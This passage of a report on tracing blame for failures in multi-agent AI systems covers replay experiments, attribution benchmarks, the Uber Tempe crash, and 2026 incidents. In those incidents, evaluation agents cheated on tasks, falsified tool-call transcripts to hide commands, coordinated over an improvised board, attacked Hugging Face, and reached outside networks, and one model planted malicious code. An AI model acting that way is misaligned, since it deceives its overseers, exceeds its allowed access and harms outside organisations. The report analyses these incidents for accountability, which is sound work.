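Across all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model scored +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is of little help in choosing a model to investigate failures. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some runs contain several independent mistakes and each model could correct only one.

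In the control, the researchers picked a step at random and left the original action in place, and 27.7 per cent of continuations still succeeded. Without this control, they could have credited those successes to a model that changed nothing useful.

These results may not carry over to an insurer. They come from one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model. The selection also excluded failures that usually disappear on a second try, such as the Decider's rare mistake in subtraction. An investigator could still test that mistake by replaying from the Decider's step and keeping the wrong result in the control.

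*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test suspected causes rather than to rank models. It divides a failed run into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes a cause of the failure and edits the plan or an instruction from the coordinating component. The system then runs three times from the point of the edit. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because the published logs in Who&When did not contain enough information to restore a run.

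After the edits, 17.6 per cent of re-runs succeeded on two sets of tasks from Who&When, 27.5 per cent on an easier set of similar questions, and 49 per cent on maths problems in a different framework. These rates are not adjusted against a control, so they probably include some recoveries due to chance.

Ma and colleagues also classified the suspected causes in the first three sets. They counted a cause as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the system carried out the edit in at least two re-runs but still failed and made little progress. Adding up the three sets gives 234 tests:

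| Verdict on the suspected cause | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partly validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

Tests were often inconclusive because the system did not carry out the edit. In one case, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the end of an article, but WebSurfer could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for jumping to the end and improved its handling of PDF files, the same kind of edit led the system to solve three tasks whose tests had been inconclusive.

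A component can be at fault even if correcting it alone doesn't fully fix the output. Correcting the Reader alone still leaves an overpayment of €100 because of the old clause. Unless the insurer counted the smaller error as progress, it would wrongly conclude that the Reader was not at fault.

### Estimating the effect of every step

Inserting a correct output requires knowing what it is. The main technique in Shah's Causal Agent Replay avoids this by re-running the same component to get a new output. It keeps the earlier steps unchanged, re-runs the later ones, and measures how much the failure rate changes. The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards.

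Re-running one step also re-runs all later ones, which can make a working component look faulty. Suppose the Reader and the Retriever work properly and the Decider makes one of its rare subtraction mistakes. In a replay from the Reader's step, the Decider runs again and will almost certainly subtract correctly. The failure disappears, so the Reader seems to have caused it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh answer still makes a measurable difference. The control in ReplayRCA addresses the same problem, because it also re-runs the later steps.

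Testing each step alone can give totals that are far off, as Shah's artificial example of two jointly responsible steps shows. The figures imply that each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time on a fresh attempt. If both original mistakes stay in place, the run always fails. If both steps get a fresh attempt, it fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, so together the original mistakes add 91 percentage points to the failure rate.

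Re-running one step while leaving the other's mistake in place lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 per cent. That credits each step with 70 points, or 140 in all. If the other step has already been re-run, the rate falls from 30 to 9 per cent, which credits each step with only 21 points. The Shapley value averages 70 and 21 to give each step 45.5 points, and these shares add up to the full drop of 91 points. Shah's estimates are within two points of these shares, but Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

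### When the replay is a different run

All of these tests assume that the restored system matches the one that failed. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that the text of a run may not be enough to reconstruct hidden state or an outside service that has since changed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found hidden state in their own software. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved the same as one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

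The saved copies did not include the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies started wrong in the same way. Once the researchers restored that position as well, every replay matched the original. Comparing replays with one another would not have revealed the problem. The insurer should instead check that a replay with nothing changed reproduces the original run.

It can be unclear what counts as reproducing a run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and internet apps. They executed the agents' saved code without calling a model, which should make replay easier. They replayed each run twice under each of two configurations, for a total of 284 replays. One configuration used the settings declared for the original runs, and the other also reset the random-number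 generator before every interaction.

| What had to match the original | Matches with declared settings | Matches with random numbers also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the 26-run gap in the top row came from harmless differences in text about when login tokens expire. The gap shrinks to four runs when the printed output doesn't have to match. An investigator who insisted on identical text would therefore reject many replays that ended in the right state.

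But a looser standard can accept replays that later behave differently. In one case, the two settings produced matching outputs, database changes and test results, but one replay had used the same login token throughout and the other had used 20. Liu and Lu then ran an extra program on both replays that logged out and tried to edit a playlist with the earliest token. Only one replay allowed the edit. A component that continued from these two replays could therefore get different results for reasons unrelated to the change under test. The study covers one old version of AppWorld and does not measure how often such differences lead to a wrong diagnosis.

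Outside services are harder to restore. In one of the replays by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run. If the policy department has deleted the old clause since the claim, the insurer needs a dated copy of the library to repeat the Retriever's search. The Decider's provider may also have withdrawn the June version of its model. Even with the same model and seed, Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced none of four calls to an outside provider's model, though they reproduced all 34 calls on a system they controlled. Four calls is a very small sample, but the result gives the insurer reason to rely on repeated runs rather than expect an exact copy.

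Luan and colleagues judged that a complete re-run reproduced the original failure 68 per cent of the time overall, compared with 81 per cent when they replayed the trace up to the failing step. The advantage of replaying was larger when there were more recorded steps to reuse.

### Payments that cannot be undone

Replaying a claim could also pay the claimant again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds no general mechanism that ties outside effects such as payments and messages to an agent's checkpoints. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent may word its request slightly differently after a restore, so the bank could treat it as a new payment. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers provide any way to roll a system back.

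The insurer should therefore replace the bank with a stand-in that records payments without making them. Shah's demonstrations use such stand-ins, and his method does not cover real tools with side effects. A stand-in can introduce its own errors, such as accepting an account number the real bank would reject.

Replay also takes more work than reading a log. Testing each of the four components with five changed runs and five controls takes 40 runs, and using 100 of each takes 800. That is probably manageable for a pipeline with four short steps, but the failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps, and the study, including its development, used about 66,000 model calls. Ma and colleagues add that building checkpoints into an existing framework takes considerable engineering work.

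### Why a rescue does not prove fault

Even a perfect replay shows only that a change would have rescued the run. Suppose the Checker approves whatever it receives unless the investigator changes its output, and its job was to compare the payment with the form and the policy. Changing one output at a time then gives these results:

| Change | Payment | Was the run rescued? | Did the component depart from its specification? |
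|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports €1,200 | €1,100 | No | Yes |
| Retriever returns the current clause | €1,500 | No | Yes |
| Decider writes €1,000 | €1,000 | Yes | No |
| Checker corrects the payment to €1,000 | €1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The Decider could have corrected the payment only by ignoring the figures it received. Canale and Soulis accept such results because they want to know which corrections work. In their example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can fix the run, so their score counts either answer as correct. They say that a study of why agents fail would also need labels for the original cause.

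An investigator looking for fault should instead use the output that the component's specification required, given the inputs it actually received. For the Decider, that is still €1,600, so the test no longer implicates it. For the Checker, the required output depends on its specification, which re-running the system can't reveal.

The investigator also has to change outputs in combination, because changing them one at a time would clear both the Reader and the Retriever, as the but-for test did.

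## Does each failure have a single culprit?

In our insurance claim, the Reader, the Retriever and the Checker all made mistakes, but most attribution methods would have to name just one of them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, assumes that even in a run of hundreds of steps, a single early decision introduces the fatal error. It also calls the labels for this step "often ambiguous".

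Sometimes a failure has a single culprit because of how the culprit is defined. When correcting any one of several steps would have rescued the run, *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the earliest, which makes the answer unique "by definition". *DeFA* (2026) instead has a language model break ties by comparing how directly each candidate explains the failure and how good the evidence is. The two methods could therefore name different culprits even if they agreed on all the candidates.

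### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three hired experts labeled 289 logs. The logs came from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, the same systems as in Who&When. The experts worked alone and were not asked to settle their differences. Each marked every step as right or wrong, explained each mistake and described what the component should have done.

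All three experts agreed on 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked as wrong. Exactly two marked another 27.8 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. Pairs of experts disagreed on up to about 60 per cent of individual steps.

In one example, two analysts read the same log but blame different steps, because one expects the system to search the web first and the other thinks it may start by writing code. Similarly, at the insurer, one expert might say that the Reader should have asked for a clearer scan when it couldn't read a digit clearly. Another might accept a best guess and blame the Checker, because its job was to compare the payment with the form.

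Some of the disagreement may come from missed mistakes rather than defensible differences of this kind. An expert would leave a step unmarked whether they overlooked the mistake or considered the step acceptable, and the experts spent about 31 minutes on each Magentic-One log, which averaged 33 steps. They also marked every mistake they saw, so the 60 per cent does not measure how often they would have chosen different culprits if they had to pick one.

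Annotators seem to agree more when the question is narrower. Those for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* had to pick one component and one step, and they agreed fairly well. Those in the study by Hu and colleagues mainly had to decide whether the AI system or the test task was to blame, and they agreed very closely. The studies used different data and measures, so the comparison is rough.

In and colleagues also claim that language models look bad at attribution because benchmarks accept only one answer. They ran each model three times on every log, ranked the steps by how many runs flagged them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

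The models clearly did better than chance, but In and colleagues changed the logs, the labels and the scoring at the same time. To isolate the effect of accepting several answers, the researchers would have had to score the same outputs both ways. Newer models also do much better on Who&When, which still accepts only one answer, so the earlier low scores were at least partly due to the models.

### Failures with no point of no return

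Replay can be used to look for a decisive step without relying on anyone's judgment. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed failed runs of simulated customer-service agents at an airline and a shop. A run counts as a success if the database ends in the right state. They stopped each failed run at every point in turn, applied the correct actions from there, and checked whether the database could still reach that state. A step was decisive if the database could reach the right state before it but not after.

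Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1 per cent, had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. The share varied enormously between settings:

| Task | Agent's model | Failures | Share with a decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| Shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| Airline | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0% |
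| Shop, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Telecoms, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Software repair | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

The first two rows make up the 596 failures, which all come from one small model that failed about nine runs in ten, so the 11.1 per cent is weak evidence about stronger agents. The share also depends on how a decisive step is defined. For software repair, Naagarajan and Streif required the program to pass its tests after they applied the known fix. When they required only that the fix could still be applied, the share of failures with a decisive step rose from 7.6 to 52.4 per cent.

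A failure without a point of no return can still have a cause. If an agent gives up on an easy request, the obvious candidates include giving up and any earlier step where a better action would have kept it going. The test can also identify a decisive step that doesn't help assign blame. In the insurance claim, the insurer could have paid the right amount until it sent the money, so the point of no return was the transfer, which came after all the mistakes.

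Other failures have several recorded errors. TRAIL is a 2025 benchmark in which people marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one error in 81.1 per cent of 143 traces from TRAIL, and about four on average. A method that must name one step has to ignore most of these errors.

### Scoring well without reading the log

When a run had no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time on three of their data sets. GPT-4o, which was given the logs, did worse on all three because it tended to look for an early cause.

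Much of that gap came from a disagreement about what "decisive" meant. Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that when a task was abandoned, the answer was the point of giving up. The model's accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent on one airline data set and from 5 to 31 per cent on the other, though the rule still beat the model on both.

The researchers acknowledge that much of the rule's success came from their own labelling convention. On 38 failures whose decisive step replay could confirm, the best simple rule got 44.2 per cent right, barely more than the 42.5 per cent expected from random guessing in such short runs.

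The labels in Who&When don't follow this convention, but simple rules still do surprisingly well on them. Always choosing the second step gives the right answer for 26.0 per cent of the short logs, compared with 25.4 per cent for the best result on those logs in the original Who&When paper.

### Cues in planted errors

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by causing failures on purpose. *Aegis* (2025) starts with successful runs, introduces errors into chosen agents, and keeps the runs that then fail. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a certain step, introduces an error there, and lets the system continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known planted error.

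Planting an error in a successful run has an advantage over asking an expert, because the researchers know what they changed and that the original run succeeded. But knowing where the error began doesn't settle which component is responsible for the failure, since a later checker may have been supposed to catch it. The rest of the run can also introduce new mistakes. Luan and colleagues found that successful runs often failed when repeated unchanged, so a benchmark builder should also continue each run without the planted error.

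Planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program on steps from *Who&When Pro*. The program scored each step in a run using only the words in that step, then picked the highest-scoring one. It found the planted error in all 311 runs from the ALFAgent system, while GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8 per cent. In runs from the smolagents system, the program found 95.2 per cent.

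In one ALFAgent run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. Recognising the mistake seems to require both steps, but the program was given only one. Xu and Gao cannot tell whether such mistakes are obvious from the step alone or whether the step contains traces of how the researchers planted them.

ALFAgent also has a cue that clearly comes from how its errors were planted. The agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs, so anyone can find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Xu and Gao trained small language models on ALFAgent's labels and got scores of at least 99.7 per cent. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the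 labels, fell by 4 and 9 points.

When a benchmark mixes planted and natural errors, the overall score can hide a difference in how well a method finds each kind. On a third benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a program that reads one turn at a time each found 50.3 per cent of errors. The program found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the planted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, because all the benchmark's coding failures had planted errors.

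### Correcting the score

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content of the log:

$$L=A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{rule}}.$$

They try three rules: one always names the first step, one the middle step, and one the last. To avoid choosing a rule that was just lucky, they pick the best one on half of the runs, score it on the other half, and repeat this with many splits. Xu and Gao also measure the method's accuracy on the failures that the simple rule gets wrong.

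Suppose the insurer tests two tracers on 100 failed claims, and the Checker is the accepted answer for 60 of them. The Checker always comes last, so always naming the last step would be right for 60 claims.

| | Last-step rule | Tracer A | Tracer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the Checker is the answer (60 claims) | 60 | 36 | 58 |
| Right when another component is (40 claims) | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 66% | 66% |
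| Gain over the rule | 0 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Accuracy where the rule fails | 0% | 75% | 20% |

Tracer B mostly repeats the rule, while Tracer A finds 30 errors that the rule misses. But Tracer A also misses 24 errors that the rule finds, so the insurer needs both measures. Tracer A's overall gain over the rule could be luck, since chance could easily produce a 30-to-24 split.

When Naagarajan and Streif applied their correction to ten published results on Who&When, six remained clearly above the best simple rule. The RAFFLES system found the labelled step in 51.6 per cent of short logs, about twice the share found by always naming the second step. The tracer trained by Zhang and colleagues also beat the rules on short logs, but its advantage on long ones was too small to be reliable. None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent logs clearly beat its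 simple rule.

The correction also preserves gains where models really do find errors. When the task was to find the first wrong step in worked solutions to maths problems, six of eight comparisons showed a reliable gain of 10.5 to 32.7 points for a language model.

### What a report of fault should contain

When several answers are defensible, an investigator should report all the serious candidates and the reasons for each. The method from In and colleagues ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, and keeps the experts' reasons and suggested corrections. This is a good starting point, but the number of people who recognise a mistake may have little to do with how much harm it did. Three readers might all notice a misspelt name while only one notices an out-of-date clause, even if the clause did more harm.

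The insurer's report could therefore combine the readers' views with the results of replay. Suppose three people read the trace of the €1,600 payment, and the Checker's instructions don't clearly say what it had to compare:

| Candidate | Reason | What it should have done | Readers who named it | Payment if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Misread the form | Report €1,200 | 3 of 3 | €1,100 |
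| Retriever | Returned an old clause | Return the current clause | 2 of 3 | €1,500 |
| Checker | Approved a wrong payment | Compare it with the form and policy | 1 of 3 | €1,000 |

The Checker comes last in the readers' ranking, but correcting it is the only one of these changes that fixes the payment by itself. The reasons also show what would resolve each disagreement. If the third reader missed the date on the clause, showing it to her should resolve hers. The argument about the Checker would continue until someone established what its job was.

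The report should also state which definition of "decisive" the investigator used and who or what read the logs. Three runs of one language model are poor evidence of agreement, because they tend to repeat the same judgement. In and colleagues found more disagreement between different models than between repeated runs of one. Three different models combined also matched the experts better, scoring 0.48 to 0.50 on the longer logs, compared with 0.37 to 0.44 for single models run three times.

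A tracer can score well on partial credit by naming too many components. On *Aegis*, where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0 per cent. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent was right 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. An insurer that accepts several names from a tracer should therefore also count how often it blames a component that was not at fault.

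Finally, the investigator must be able to report that no single step was decisive. If an agent stopped investigating a claim it could still have settled, the useful findings are when it stopped, what it could have done next, and whether its instructions required it to stop.

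## What have investigations of real failures been able to attribute?

After a serious failure, human investigators, unlike an automatic tracer, can interview staff, visit the scene, and ask a company for data that its ordinary logs leave out. How much they can attribute still depends on which records survive and who controls them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

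| Seconds before impact | What the system took the woman for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Will stay where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Will stay where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Will travel along the next lane, or stay where it is |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Will stay where it is |
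| 2.5 | Bicycle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system was allowed to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it was too late for that, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

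The system reported no sensor or system failures. Classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle is clearly a fault, given a classifier's purpose, but the braking software did what its designers had specified.

The design relied on the operator to step in. A camera facing her showed that she spent 34 per cent of the driving time on public roads looking down towards the centre console, including most of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been attending to a tablet connected to the driving system. But the tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

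The video from the forward-facing camera could have misled the investigators in the operator's favour. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if nobody could have reacted in time. Investigators visited the road at the same hour a few days later and found that people could see considerably further than the video showed. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

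The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the "probable cause". It also listed contributing factors:

- Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.
- The pedestrian, whose blood tested positive for drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
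- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The evidence doesn't obviously support this ranking, because several other changes might also have saved her. The car had Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

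An attentive operator, an active Volvo system or better Uber software could each have prevented the death, so the but-for test doesn't show why only the operator's inattention should be the probable cause. The NTSB's choice resembles the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that assigns blame to the verifier whose job was to catch an earlier mistake. The operator is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had enough time and a good enough view to act. But Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the footage that would have shown where operators were looking.

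Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, an Arizona prosecutor, said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The NTSB's list of contributing factors was not meant to determine legal liability. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and a federal statute prohibits the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

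### Twelve hundred agents and one intrusion

Investigators of the Tempe crash had to follow only one car and one operator. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. They were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

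METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes why they did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that many agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. These agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually include this check.

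Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but METR says the report notes any redactions that were important to its conclusions.

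### How far the agents' parts could be separated

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. An investigator who accepted the first set as complete could have blamed a few visible agents for work that others did.

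OpenAI then searched more broadly for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author or an author's script, but could not trace the last one. With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be as low as 95 per cent, which is still high for such a large incident.

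The investigators could therefore describe what particular agents contributed. The agent that set up the main message board also suggested looking for Hugging Face login credentials. Another agent found some, and the next day found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A third gained deeper access and began coordinating the others. A fourth, which organised much of the earlier cheating, sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

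It is much less clear whether any one of them was necessary. Other agents had started a different message board about five hours before the main one. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, and at least three seem to have falsified records of their actions before the agent whose technique spread did so. If one agent had stopped, another might well have done the same thing, just as the winner of an 11–0 election would still have won without any one of the votes. METR did not test this by replaying the incident, and OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

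At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified tool calls, a problem the Tempe investigators did not report. In some, the agent made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR's first search for deception missed the falsifications altogether. Those it later found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The agents themselves had trouble telling who had sent which message. They chose their own names on the board, and one reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys for this.

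METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR reports that the model's analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent being examined. For example, when one agent wrote an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's software, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR checked samples by hand but expects that errors remain, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

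### What OpenAI blamed

The other 95 per cent or so of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise says the incident was "primarily driven by" an internal model operating under reduced safeguards. The internal model's larger share doesn't prove that it was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing that would require knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI launched and how long they ran, and OpenAI withheld some of these numbers.

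According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI's technical report treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended) as much as a failure of security. The report's plan of action covers the company's infrastructure, monitoring and incident response as well as model training.

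People at OpenAI also had chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to METR, OpenAI investigated an outage in early July, paused some evaluations, and replaced the shared software that the agents had been misusing. It then approved a restart on 7 July. The replacement erased the messages on the earlier board, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

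METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well the safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they helped each other so readily, but METR could not pursue this. METR also had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. It could therefore check who did what on the message board much better than it could check OpenAI's explanation of why nobody prevented the behaviour.

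### When three developers blamed one supplier

In another group of incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during security tests and compromised outside organisations. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular, a security-testing company, operated the test environments in all three cases. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* adds that all three developers named Irregular, and that OpenAI attributed its models' internet access to a "testing environment misconfiguration".

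Irregular largely agrees that the models did not have to break out. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it said the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate software from other systems. The statement makes the models sound less alarming, but it also suggests that the environment Irregular ran was not fully isolated.

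Irregular later published findings from an internal investigation. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* says the findings added nothing to earlier disclosures and omitted the total number of incidents. Without that total, readers can't tell how often the models attacked outsiders when they could. If they did so in only three of hundreds of tests with the same mistake, an investigator would want to know what was different about those three. If they did so every time, their behaviour would need more explanation than the configuration would.

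Three developers had the same problem with the same supplier, which is good evidence that the supplier's environment contributed. But a model also had to attack something outside its task, because internet access alone does not compromise an organisation. According to an account of one incident quoted by The Record, the agent went to "extensive lengths" to attack PyPI, a public library of software packages.

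In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive real developers and plant malicious code in a real project. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said that the attempts failed and that no model had escaped its sandbox. So a model can go beyond its task even when nobody has misconfigured its access. In the incidents at Irregular, the open connection and the model's behaviour both look like but-for causes, so blaming the configuration alone would be incomplete.

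The developers are in a similar position to our insurer when it blames a supplier for a misread form. Irregular may well have departed from its specification, but each developer chose to run a potentially dangerous model in Irregular's environment and could have asked for proof that it was closed. How much blame Irregular should bear depends partly on whether the contracts let the developers inspect the environment or made Irregular solely responsible for isolating it.

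### Who held the logs

The NTSB received most of its information about the driving system from Uber, but Volvo's recorders had captured some of the same data about the car's movements, and the two sets agreed. Police obtained records of the operator's streaming from the companies that supplied the videos, and neither she nor Uber could change those records.

Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was harder to establish because Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems, but OpenAI had the transcripts that could identify the agents. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI, after its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

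A company that holds the logs may still admit fault. OpenAI held nearly all the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and named several of its own failings, though Irregular's customers emphasised Irregular's mistake. OpenAI would have struggled to deny involvement once Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion, and a frank account may also have helped its reputation. Control of the logs seems to matter most because it affects which explanations outsiders can check. METR, for example, could revise its view of the incident only after OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts.

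Outside investigators who depend on an invitation may also write more cautiously. METR says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB has a mandate from Congress to investigate and doesn't depend on Uber's goodwill for its next case.

The NTSB also had more time. It adopted its report 20 months after the crash, whereas METR published about six weeks after the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects such work to take weeks or months.

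In 2025, investigators also had no settled method for analysing the root causes of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) examined a draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which called for companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. The EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis.

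## What does the law do when the faulty part cannot be identified?

Someone who sues over an accident usually has less evidence than the NTSB or METR had. They may know only that something went wrong out of their sight, among several people who all deny responsibility. Courts faced this problem long before AI, and some of their solutions let a claimant win without identifying who was at fault.

### A barrel, an operation and a hunting trip

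In Byrne v Boadle, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or why. The court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and left it to the dealer to prove otherwise. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when that kind of accident rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

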